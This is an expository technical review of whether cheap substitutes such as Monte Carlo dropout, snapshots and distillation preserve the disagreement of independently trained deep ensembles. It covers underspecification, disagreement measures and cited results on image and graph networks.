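# Whether Cheap Ensembles and Distilled Networks Keep the Disagreement of Independently Trained Models

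## What disagreement between models is for and how it is measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts from random starting values. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts, usually score about the same on ordinary test images, but they give different answers on some inputs, especially unfamiliar ones. Engineers use this disagreement as a warning that the training data did not determine how the model should answer. When the networks disagree on an input, a system can hand it to a person, decline to answer, or queue it for labelling.

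Using disagreement between models as a warning takes a lot of compute, because the standard method is to train and run several whole networks. Substitutes that need less compute run one network many times with random parts switched off (dropout sampling), save copies at several points of one training run (snapshots), attach several output layers to one shared body, or train a single network to imitate an ensemble (distillation). A substitute can match the accuracy of separately trained networks without preserving their disagreement, so disagreement has to be measured separately from accuracy.

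### Underspecification

Suppose someone trains two networks to tell cows from camels, using a collection of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network learns to distinguish the animals by shape, while the other learns to distinguish grass from sand. Both label every training photograph correctly and do equally well on photographs from the same collection that were held out of training, so no test on that collection could tell the networks apart. But if they are given a photograph of a cow on a beach, the first network labels it "cow" and the second labels it "camel".

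D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit. In a neural network, the predictor that training returns depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. Using stress tests, which evaluate models on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour, they found that networks identical except for the seed can rely on different shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere, such as using grass in the background to recognise cows.

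Disagreement between models can't reveal every shortcut, because some shortcuts don't come from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they already suspect. The ink reflects the surgeon's judgment, which may rest on information missing from the image, so the best-scoring predictor has to use it. Retraining from a new seed should then reproduce the defect. Ten such networks would all be wrong on an unmarked lesion, and because they would agree with one another, comparing them would not reveal the error.

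The doubt about the cow on the beach is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more photographs of cows on beaches would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell what animal it contains, and more photographs of the same quality would not remove it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this split as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen model and input features.

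### The deep ensemble and its price

The deep ensemble is the standard of comparison. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. M networks of the same design each start from their own random weights and train separately on the whole dataset, shuffled in a different random order for each network. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities. The recommended default is M = 5. This report calls each network in the ensemble a member, and uses the same word for a head, dropout sample or snapshot that plays the same part in a cheaper method.

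Random starts are enough to make ensemble members differ. An older technique, bagging, gives each member a different random resample of the data, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results when they tried it. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so the first five networks gave most of the gain in accuracy. Training computation, memory and the computation for every prediction all keep growing in proportion to the number of networks. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports these requirements for an ensemble of four copies of ResNet-18, a common, modestly sized image network. The ensemble had 44.7 million weights and took an hour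 and a quarter to train, compared with 11.2 million weights and fifteen minutes for a single network. Training the networks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

When training takes an hour and a quarter, as it does for a network of that size, there is little reason to look for a substitute for the full ensemble. Substitutes matter more for large models, where even a single training run is expensive, and for systems that must answer quickly or run on small devices. Training happens only once, but inference, the running of the trained model, takes M times as much computation on every input.

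### Three test sets

Much of the evidence on image classifiers comes from the same three test sets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 training images and a separate test set. The test images resemble the training images and represent ordinary use.

CIFAR-10-C contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 types of corruption, each at five levels of intensity. The correct labels stay the same, so researchers can measure how accuracy falls as the corruption gets worse. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has no correct label for a house number, so researchers can't measure its accuracy and instead check whether its output indicates that something is wrong. Such inputs are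 called out-of-distribution (OOD).

### Four ways to put a number on disagreement

The simplest measure counts differing labels. For two members f and g and N test inputs,

D = (number of inputs on which f and g choose different labels) / N

D is easy to interpret, but weak networks inflate it because networks that make many mistakes have many chances to make different ones. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) therefore divides D by the error rate, 1 − a, where a is the accuracy of the member being compared.

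Their formula for an idealised case, two ten-class classifiers whose mistakes are unrelated, shows how much dividing disagreement by the error rate corrects for accuracy. The classifiers differ on about 19% of inputs if both are 90% accurate, and on about 62% if both are 60% accurate. The weaker pair's raw disagreement is about three times as high, even though the mistakes are equally unrelated in both pairs. Dividing by the error rate gives 1.9 for the stronger pair and 1.6 for the weaker one, so the correction is good but not exact. It matters most under distribution shift, where accuracy drops for every method and raw disagreement would rise for that reason alone.

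Counting labels throws away the probabilities. Mutual information keeps them. Write pₘ(c) for the probability that member m gives to label c, and q(c) for the average over the M members. The entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), is zero when all the probability sits on one label and largest when every label is equally likely. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the members:

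MI = H(q) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

To see where the name comes from, pick a member at random and draw a label from its probabilities. Mutual information is how much the identity of the member tells an observer about the label. If all members predict the same thing, it tells the observer nothing, and MI is zero. Writing out the logarithms and regrouping gives a second form:

MI = (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) ln [p(c) / q(c)]

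The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so MI is the members' average distance from their consensus. Statisticians call this quantity the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the members. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on efficient model evaluation, gives a proof that the two are equal when every member is equally likely to be selected. Papers use both names for this measure.

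H(q) is usually read as total uncertainty, the average member entropy as its aleatoric part, and MI as its epistemic part. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains the epistemic part as the information that the true outcome would provide about the model's parameters. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) raises a serious objection to this reading, arguing that MI measures conflict among hypotheses and is a poor measure of ignorance. If all members of an ensemble spread their probability evenly over the labels because none has learned anything relevant, MI is zero, so a low MI does not prove that the members have learned anything. The objection has limited force here because underspecification produces exactly the conflict that MI measures, between predictors that fit the same data.

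The last measure is the variance of the predicted probabilities. For one label c,

V(c) = (1/M) Σ [pₘ(c) − q(c)]²

and researchers then add or average over labels. It needs no logarithms and behaves much like mutual information in simple cases.

### A worked example

Consider ensembles of two members facing a choice between two labels.

| Predictions of the two members | Average | Entropy of the average (nats) | Different labels? | Mutual information (nats) | Variance, per label |
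|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | no | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | yes | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | yes | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.795, 0.205) | 0.51 | no | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Two models that both predict (0.5, 0.5) have the same average prediction as two that predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). The models in the first pair are both uncertain, while those in the second are nearly certain and contradict each other, as the shape network and the background network do over the cow on the beach. For the second pair, the average prediction has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.056 nats, and the difference is 0.637 nats.

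The lower rows show that the measures can also contradict one another. Members at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) disagree fully if only their labels are compared, but their mutual information is only 0.02. Mutual information is seven times as high for members at (0.99, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.4), even though they choose the same label. A method that does well on one measure may do less well on another, so it matters which measure a study used.

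### Why the numbers do not travel between studies

The same two predictions can get different disagreement values depending on the units and the formula. The contradicting pair has a mutual information of 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits with base-2 logarithms. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of the members' divergences from the average, without dividing by M, which gives 1.27. Gillis and Trappenberg list measures that compare members two at a time. For this pair, the average pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence is 2.25 nats and the average pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.32.

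Fort and colleagues report a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.384 on SVHN for five independently trained networks, and Zamyatin and colleagues report 0.277 for four. These figures may not be comparable, because the formula that Fort and colleagues print sums over members instead of averaging. If they computed it as printed, the figure comparable with 0.277 is 0.384 divided by five, or about 0.08, and their ensemble disagrees less than the one Zamyatin and colleagues tested.

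The number of members also affects measured disagreement, because mutual information cannot exceed ln M for M members, which is 0.69 for two and 1.61 for five. Network design and length of training affect it too. The safe comparison is the ratio, within one study, of the substitute's disagreement to that of a deep ensemble with the same number of members, computed on the same inputs with the same formula. Constant factors, such as the one between bits and nats, then cancel.

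### What "preserving disagreement" can mean

A claim that a cheap method keeps the disagreement of a deep ensemble can mean four things, and they ask for progressively more.

The least demanding test is whether a substitute shows the same amount of disagreement as the ensemble on ordinary test data. In the experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues, the deep ensemble of four networks had an average mutual information of 0.037 on CIFAR-10, and a substitute would pass by coming close to that. This test is weak because the networks were right on about 95% of these images, so there was little disagreement to reproduce and little need for it as a warning.

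A more useful requirement is that a substitute's disagreement grow as much as the deep ensemble's under distribution shift. The same deep ensemble's disagreement rose from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176 on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10-C images, nearly five times as high, and to 0.277 on house numbers, about seven and a half times as high. A substitute whose disagreement stayed at 0.037 on all inputs would match the deep ensemble on the clean test set but would give no warning that the inputs had shifted.

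The three averages above don't show which inputs cause the disagreement. Adding random noise to one network's outputs, with more noise for blurrier images, could reproduce all three without providing any information about which inputs are unlike the training data. A stricter requirement is that the substitute rank inputs by disagreement in the same order as the deep ensemble. Researchers usually test part of this with the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good AUROC shows that a method separates the two groups, but not that it orders the inputs within either group as a deep ensemble would.

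The amount of disagreement can also fall without making the ranking of inputs worse. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained ensembles of increasingly wide, simple networks on handwritten digits. As the networks widened, mutual information fell while accuracy held steady, and the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing improved slightly. An engineer who only needs a threshold on mutual information could simply lower it. But reading the value as a degree of ignorance would lead to the conclusion that the wider networks had less to be unsure about, which nothing in the experiment supports.

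The most demanding meaning is that the members rely on different cues, such as one on shape and another on background. Such an ensemble would guard against underspecification in general, including on kinds of input that nobody thought to test. This meaning is also the hardest to establish, because disagreement is only indirect evidence for it. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) grouped the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured some of the training images by class, so that colour became a shortcut. They trained deep ensembles of three networks and tested them on images of the digit 0, which belongs to none of the classes. With a strong enough colour shortcut, the members were almost fully confident and contradicted each other on most images, and mutual information came close to its maximum. Without the shortcut, confidence and disagreement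 varied widely from image to image, and few images split the members completely.

Wimmer and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcuts produce conflicting hypotheses, since at most one member can have found the true rule. That is plausible, but a zero has no correct class, so three networks that had all learned colour could also have disagreed once colour stopped helping. The authors also point out the opposite danger, that every member may settle on the same shortcut, leaving no conflict to observe. To find out which cues the members use, an experimenter needs inputs whose cues suggest different answers, such as the cow on the beach, and has to record each member's answer.

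### Why the usual scores miss it

Papers on cheap ensembles mostly report accuracy and calibration, and often the entropy of the averaged prediction. None of these metrics tests any of the four meanings because, as the table above shows, they all depend on the members only through the average q. Two ensembles with the same average on every input have the same accuracy, calibration error and entropy, even if one has identical members and the other has members that disagree on every input.

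Averaging improves accuracy when ensemble members make different mistakes, so a gain in accuracy over a single network may indicate some diversity. But a better single network can produce the same gain without an ensemble.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Temperature scaling can calibrate a single network on ordinary data by dividing its raw outputs by one number chosen on held-out examples. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that this correction does not make a model's confidence respond to its own lack of knowledge, and that a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong when the data distribution shifts.

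The entropy of the averaged prediction rises on unfamiliar inputs even with a single network, so it does not isolate disagreement. Zamyatin and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.073 for one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.327 on the corrupted images and 0.480 on house numbers. For the deep ensemble, mutual information, which measures disagreement, made up only about 27% of the entropy on clean images, 30% on corrupted ones and 33% on house numbers. The rest was the average entropy of the members' individual predictions.

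Detection scores need to be interpreted with the same care. Zamyatin and colleagues computed their AUROC on house numbers from the highest probability in the averaged prediction, a common choice. The deep ensemble scored 0.924, compared with 0.893 for the single network.

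## What the disagreement of a deep ensemble tells us

A substitute that reproduces a deep ensemble's disagreement also reproduces its weaknesses, so the deep ensemble needs testing first. Networks trained from different seeds behave differently on unfamiliar data, but it is much less settled whether their disagreement carries information that a single network lacks. On some kinds of data, the members hardly disagree.

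### Networks that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from electronic health records. They retrained each system, changing only an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, that did not affect the ordinary test score. They then stress-tested the resulting networks. Some tests compare performance across subgroups, such as people with different skin types. Others change the whole test set, by adding noise to photographs or by using images from a different instrument. Others alter one input at a time and check whether the output changes when it should not.

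D'Amour and colleagues looked for a spread between networks as evidence of underspecification, because a loss of accuracy that all the networks share can have other causes, as with the surgeons' ink marks. They found such evidence in all four applications, with effects on fairness as well as robustness.

The difference in accuracy between two networks sets a minimum on how often they disagree. Suppose one network labels 80% of the stress-test inputs correctly and another labels 70% correctly. Wherever they choose the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so they must choose different labels on at least 10% of the inputs. But comparing their accuracies does not show which inputs those are, and disagreement is a useful warning only if it occurs on inputs the networks are likely to get wrong.

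### Disagreement at equal uncertainty

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested the usual argument for deep ensembles and found no support for it. The argument is that the training data constrain the members less as inputs become less familiar, so their predictions differ more, and that this disagreement is a signal no single network can give.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σ p(c)², which is zero when all the probability sits on one label. For an ensemble with average prediction q,

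U(q) = V + (1/M) Σ U(pₘ)

where V is the variance of the members' probabilities, added over the labels. The equation has the same shape as the one for mutual information: total uncertainty is disagreement plus the average uncertainty of the members. For the contradicting pair at (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), U(q) is 0.50, of which disagreement supplies 0.48 and the members' own uncertainty 0.02.

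Both terms can grow on shifted data. Abe and colleagues asked whether disagreement grows more than expected from the members' own uncertainty. They trained five networks of each design, with ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. For shifted data they used newly collected versions of both test sets, artificially corrupted images, and CINIC-10, which has the CIFAR-10 classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet.

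The researchers computed the members' disagreement, V, and their average uncertainty for every image. V tended to be higher on the shifted images, as earlier researchers had found. They then compared only images with the same average uncertainty, such as an ordinary photograph and a shifted photograph both at 0.3. Repeating this at every level of uncertainty gave one curve of expected disagreement for ordinary images and another for shifted images, and the two curves almost coincided.

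The raw averages can differ even when the curves do not. In an invented example, disagreement averages 0.01 on images that the members find easy and 0.20 on images they find hard, for both familiar and shifted images. If 10% of the familiar images and 40% of the shifted images are hard, average disagreement is 0.029 on the familiar images and 0.086 on the shifted ones. The second average is about three times as high only because more of the shifted images are hard.

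In the main examples the two curves differed by about 1% in area. To see whether such differences could be chance, Abe and colleagues pooled the familiar and shifted images, shuffled them, split them again and recomputed the difference, 100 times. In many cases the real difference could not be distinguished from the shuffled ones. The appendix to *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* contains exceptions, such as a sizeable increase in variance for DenseNet-169 networks on the most severe Gaussian noise, but they are not consistent across network designs and corruptions.

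Some models behave differently. The same appendix describes a Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps a distribution over possible functions, fitted to 25 points between 0 and 5. The variance over functions was much higher between −5 and 0, where the model had no data, even at equal noise. This is a one-dimensional toy problem, but it shows that a model can meet the standard Abe and colleagues set for deep ensembles.

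The result undercuts the claim that disagreement detects shift independently of the members' average uncertainty. That average already roughly predicts how much the members will disagree, so measuring their disagreement adds little information about whether the image comes from a shifted source. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric. Results from the ResNet-18 ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues tested are consistent with this. On house numbers, the members' average entropy rose more than fivefold, and their disagreement also rose.

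Raw disagreement still rises under shift, however, and a threshold on it will flag more of the shifted images. All the shifted test sets kept the classes of the training data, so the experiment does not cover inputs from other classes, such as house numbers.

A more important limit is that disagreement can still add information about a single image when the curves match. Whether two nearly certain members agree or contradict each other, their average uncertainty is close to zero. If they contradict each other, at least one is wrong, which cannot be seen from either network's confidence. If such contradictions were equally common among confident predictions on familiar and shifted images, the curves would coincide, but each contradiction would still be a good reason to send the image to a person.

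### Whether one larger network would do

Abe and colleagues also argue that disagreement reflects something a larger single network would supply. They use the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the correct label counts as 1 and the others as 0, so a lower score is better. On every input, the ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly V, so disagreement equals the gain from averaging.

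Abe and colleagues compared the gain from ensembling with the gain from widening a network. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4, had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected version. Their per-image improvements over one ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.77 on the new one. Both improvements subtract the same small network's score, which by itself raises the correlation. But this is also true of the controls, which compared ensembles with ensembles and single networks with single networks. The correlations in the controls were not significantly different, so the ensemble and the wider network seem to help on much the same images.

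This matters more for accuracy than for warnings. On a new input, where nobody has the correct label, an engineer can measure disagreement but can't compute the gain from a wider network. The engineer could run the small network and the wide one to see where they differ, but the two networks would then be serving as an ensemble.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* also tests whether ensembles do better on shifted data than their scores on familiar data predict. Among single networks, error on a shifted test set closely follows error on the familiar one, and the deep ensembles lay on the same line. So did the substitutes in the appendix that take less compute. These were two dropout models and ten MIMO models on ImageNet, and three of each on CIFAR-10. A MIMO model is a single network that processes several inputs at once and returns a prediction for each. The text also names BatchEnsemble,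 whose members share most of their weights, but the appendix includes no BatchEnsemble models in its counts.

These results are not evidence that dropout or MIMO keeps the disagreement of a deep ensemble, because the plots show error, likelihood, Brier score and calibration, which are all computed from the final prediction.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, dispute part of this account. They argue that averaging beats the average member in any collection of models, however poor, so the Brier identity cannot explain why a deep ensemble beats even its best member. They trained 100 networks in each of 30 settings. Within a setting, the networks gave quite different probabilities to the correct label on individual images, but the distribution of those probabilities over the whole test set was practically the same for every network. They conclude that ensembling and enlarging a network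 work by different mechanisms, even though the gains from the two correlate.

Their dispute with Abe and colleagues is mainly about accuracy, but the shared distribution also means that networks can score nearly the same on a whole test set and still differ widely on single images.

### Disagreement between ensembles

If a larger network can act as an ensemble, several larger networks may disagree less than several smaller ones. Kirsch develops this idea by considering S deep ensembles of M networks each and treating each ensemble's averaged prediction as if it came from one member. As M grows, every average approaches the expected prediction over all possible training runs, so in the limit the S averages are identical and the mutual information between them is zero. The variance between the averages shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so the variance between ensembles of twelve networks is about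 a twelfth of the variance between single networks.

The chain rule for mutual information shows where the disagreement goes:

MI among all S × M networks = MI between the ensembles + average MI within the ensembles

If two networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and two predict (0.01, 0.99), the mutual information among the four is 0.64 nats. When each network is paired with one that contradicts it, both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), so all 0.64 nats are within the pairs and none are between them. When each is paired with one that agrees with it, all 0.64 nats are between the pairs and none are within them. The grouping changes how the disagreement is split between the two terms, but not the total. As the ensembles grow, the term within each ensemble approaches the total, so the term between them approaches zero.

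Kirsch demonstrated the effect with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, identified as ResNet-50 in a figure caption but as Wide-ResNet-28-1, a much narrower design, in the text. He treated them first as 24 single networks, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell on images of house numbers, and the AUROC for separating those images from CIFAR-10 images gradually fell too. Kirsch judges the loss modest but large enough to cancel the advantage over simpler confidence scores.

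Part of the fall in mutual information may come from having fewer groups, since with two groups it cannot exceed 0.69 nats. A small regression example avoids this problem because Kirsch kept the number of ensembles at ten while raising the size of each from 1 network to 64. Disagreement between the ensembles still fell.

Everything up to this point follows from averaging. Kirsch also hypothesizes that a wide network already averages over many different parts inside itself, which he calls implicit ensembling. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles, with most of the disagreement hidden within each member, and the problem would be worst for the largest models.

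His experiment with digits and pictures of clothing is consistent with this. Each ensemble had ten networks.

| Width of the networks | MI on digits (nats) | MI on clothing (nats) | Clothing ÷ digits | AUROC from MI | AUROC from entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 8.9 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

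Disagreement on clothing halved while disagreement on digits fell to a quarter, so the ratio between them doubled, which fits the slight improvement in detection. The entropy of the averaged prediction did slightly better than mutual information at every width, so isolating the disagreement did not help on this task. Digits may be an easy test. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment he reproduced, found that detection got significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

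If a wide network contains hidden disagreement, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch searched a single network of width ×64, trained on digits, for ten subsets of its weights that differed as much as possible while each still fitted the training data. The mutual information of these ten subnetworks nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks of the full width. Their AUROC was closer to that of an ensemble of narrower networks, and the entropy of their average prediction detected clothing images less well than the original single network did.

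The search rewarded differences between the subsets, so it may have created disagreement that played no part in the original network's predictions. Kirsch says that the result is consistent with implicit ensembling but does not prove it, and that the fall in wide networks may have other explanations.

He also tried large pretrained image networks, removing the step that averages over regions of the image and treating each region as an ensemble member. For networks of the ResNet family, disagreement between regions was often better than the original network's entropy at identifying images to reject, but calibration got worse. He describes the overall results as mixed but promising. Regions can also disagree simply because they show different things, such as a cow in one and only grass in another, and this kind of disagreement reveals little about what the training data left undetermined.

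### Graph networks whose members agree

In some applications, the members of a deep ensemble disagree little. A graph consists of nodes with edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Message-passing graph networks repeatedly combine each node's data with that of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, trained deep ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets, ranging from road traffic to molecules.

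The study measured how much more probability the ensemble gave to the correct answers than a single network did. The gain was roughly 20% in the image studies used for comparison, but below 1% on the graph classification tasks. On regression tasks, where the network predicts a number, it was typically about 5% and at best about 14%.

Disagreement was low as well. In classification, mutual information divided by the logarithm of the number of classes rarely exceeded 0.1. A low value alone proves little, because the image ensemble of Zamyatin and colleagues scores only about 0.016 on clean CIFAR-10 by the same measure, but its networks were right about 95% of the time. On CiteSeer, one of the graph datasets, single networks were right on only 71% of nodes, and the ensemble did not usefully improve accuracy or likelihood, so its members were making largely the same mistakes.

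Distribution shift did not make the members disagree much either. For two datasets, Vieira and colleagues held out the nodes with the most tightly connected neighbourhoods for testing. On Artnetviews, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but its gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 3%. On Tolokers2, the gain stayed below 1%. Likelihood measures disagreement only indirectly, but if the members had given the correct label very different probabilities, averaging them would have produced a noticeable gain.

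The networks had almost no functional diversity, even though their weights differed. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the members' weights into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that the members' weights were far apart.

The explanation they offer for tasks on nodes rests on smoothness. All members fit the labels at the training nodes, so they agree there. If their predictions also change little from one node to the next, they have no room to separate in between. Let the energy of a set of predictions be the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the two ends. When the members fit the training labels exactly,

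total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, E is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes.

Suppose, for example, that the two ends of a three-node chain have the labels 0 and 1, and the members predict the middle node. The smoothest prediction is 0.5, so E = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and λ is 2 because the middle node has two edges to labelled nodes. If the members' average energy is at most 0.7, the variance of their predictions is at most (0.7 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.1. Message passing tends to keep the energy low, which limits how much the members can disagree.

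The bound leaves out how training proceeds, and smoothness cannot fully explain the result. On a dataset of traffic speeds, the deep ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, and its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.39. A constant prediction that ignored the road network scored 1.37. A Bayesian graph network of the same family, which samples many sets of weights around one solution, scored 1.32, so a message-passing network could produce useful uncertainty on this data.

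On data like these, a deep ensemble's disagreement is close to zero, so a substitute could match it with five copies of one network, which have zero disagreement. A match is therefore informative only where the separately trained networks disagree and their disagreement helps identify inputs on which they fail.

Image classifiers easily pass the first test, but the result of Abe and colleagues makes the second harder to judge from averages. A method that takes less compute could reproduce the rise in disagreement under shift merely because its members become less certain on hard images. Inputs on which separately trained networks confidently contradict each other are more informative. If the substitute's members all give the same confident answer on those inputs, it loses the warning that disagreement provides, even if its average disagreement looks right.

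## Dropout samples and snapshots from one training run

Monte Carlo dropout and snapshot ensembles take all their members from one training run. This avoids training several networks, but the members lack the separate random starts that make the members of a deep ensemble differ, so their disagreement has to come from something else.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training aid. Each training step sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, typically 10% to 20%, so that the network cannot rely on any single unit. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training and run the whole network, with its weights scaled down to make up for the extra units.

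Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time. The network makes T predictions on the same input, each with a new random mask that decides which units to drop, and each masked network counts as a member of the ensemble. The average of the T predictions is the answer, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

Dropout sampling needs one training run and one stored set of weights, and it works on any network trained with dropout. It saves no compute at inference. Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021), in *Ex uno plures*, ran 30 forward passes per input to get the best results from dropout, six times as many as a deep ensemble of five networks needs.

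Gal and Ghahramani's case for the method rests on Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian treatment of a network starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and narrows it in the light of the data. The narrowed distribution is the posterior, and the spread of predictions under the posterior is what disagreement between ensemble members is supposed to estimate. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so statisticians choose a simpler family of distributions and look for the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. In the family that corresponds to dropout, each weight matrix W is a fixed matrix M with random columns set to zero:

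W = M · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, together with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), approximately minimises this divergence for a deep Gaussian process, a version of the Gaussian process with several layers. When the network predicts a number, the variance of its prediction is

variance = 1/τ + sample variance of the T predictions, with τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

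Here N is the number of training examples, λ is the weight-decay strength and l is a length-scale chosen in advance. The term 1/τ represents noise in the data and is the same for every input. Only the sample variance changes from input to input, and it serves as the measure of disagreement.

In one demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with four or five hidden layers on about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, then used them to predict values far beyond the period of the data. With dropout switched off, a network predicted an implausible value with high confidence. The prediction was still implausible with dropout on, but the masked networks differed enough to show that it was unreliable. The amount of disagreement depended on the network's design. For a network with a different activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, Gal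 and Ghahramani drew the uncertainty band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it easier to see.

### A spread that depends on the dropout rate

If dropout approximates a posterior, its spread should shrink as evidence accumulates. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread exactly for a very simple network, which adds up K weights and drops each with probability r. If it trains by squared error on target numbers with average ȳ, all the weights converge to the same value, and the variance of the output is

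Var = K r (1 − r) ȳ² / (K − K r + r)²

The formula doesn't include the number of training examples or their scatter. With 500 weights and an average target of 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 numbers scattered around 10, first with a standard deviation of 1 and then with a standard deviation of 10. At a rate of 0.2, the dropout variance was 0.058 in the first case and 0.076 in the second. By contrast, the ordinary statistical uncertainty about the average of 3,200 numbers has a variance of about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, and it would halve if the amount of data doubled.

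*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves more generally that copying every example in a dataset, any number of times, leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The paper describes this case as somewhat contrived, but here, as in the simple network, the dropout rate rather than the data determines the spread.

Verdoja and Kyrki also found that the variance grows with the square of the predicted value, so a prediction of 20 gets four times the variance of a prediction of 10 even if the data support both equally well. In a small nonlinear network trained on noisy data with a constant average, the variance disappeared. Training had set all the network's weights to zero, so its prediction came only from the bias of its last layer. Dropout doesn't change that bias, so every mask gave the same prediction.

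Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating its posterior. The user picks a dropout rate between zero, where every member is the whole network, and one, where every member's weights are all zero. They also object that dropout gives the true function zero probability. In their example, a model with ten weights has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masked versions, none of which is correct.

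This second objection applies equally to a deep ensemble, which spreads its probability over perhaps five sets of weights. A more important difference is that dropout samples all come from one trained solution, while the networks in a deep ensemble can reach unrelated solutions. All 1,024 masked versions consist of the same ten numbers, with some replaced by zeros.

People often choose the dropout rate for accuracy. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) used a rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 but 0.05 on ImageNet, where 0.1 performed badly. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used a grid search over settings and selected a rate of 0.125 because it gave the highest accuracy. In Verdoja and Kyrki's formula, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the variance by slightly more than half, although the network has learned nothing more about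 its task.

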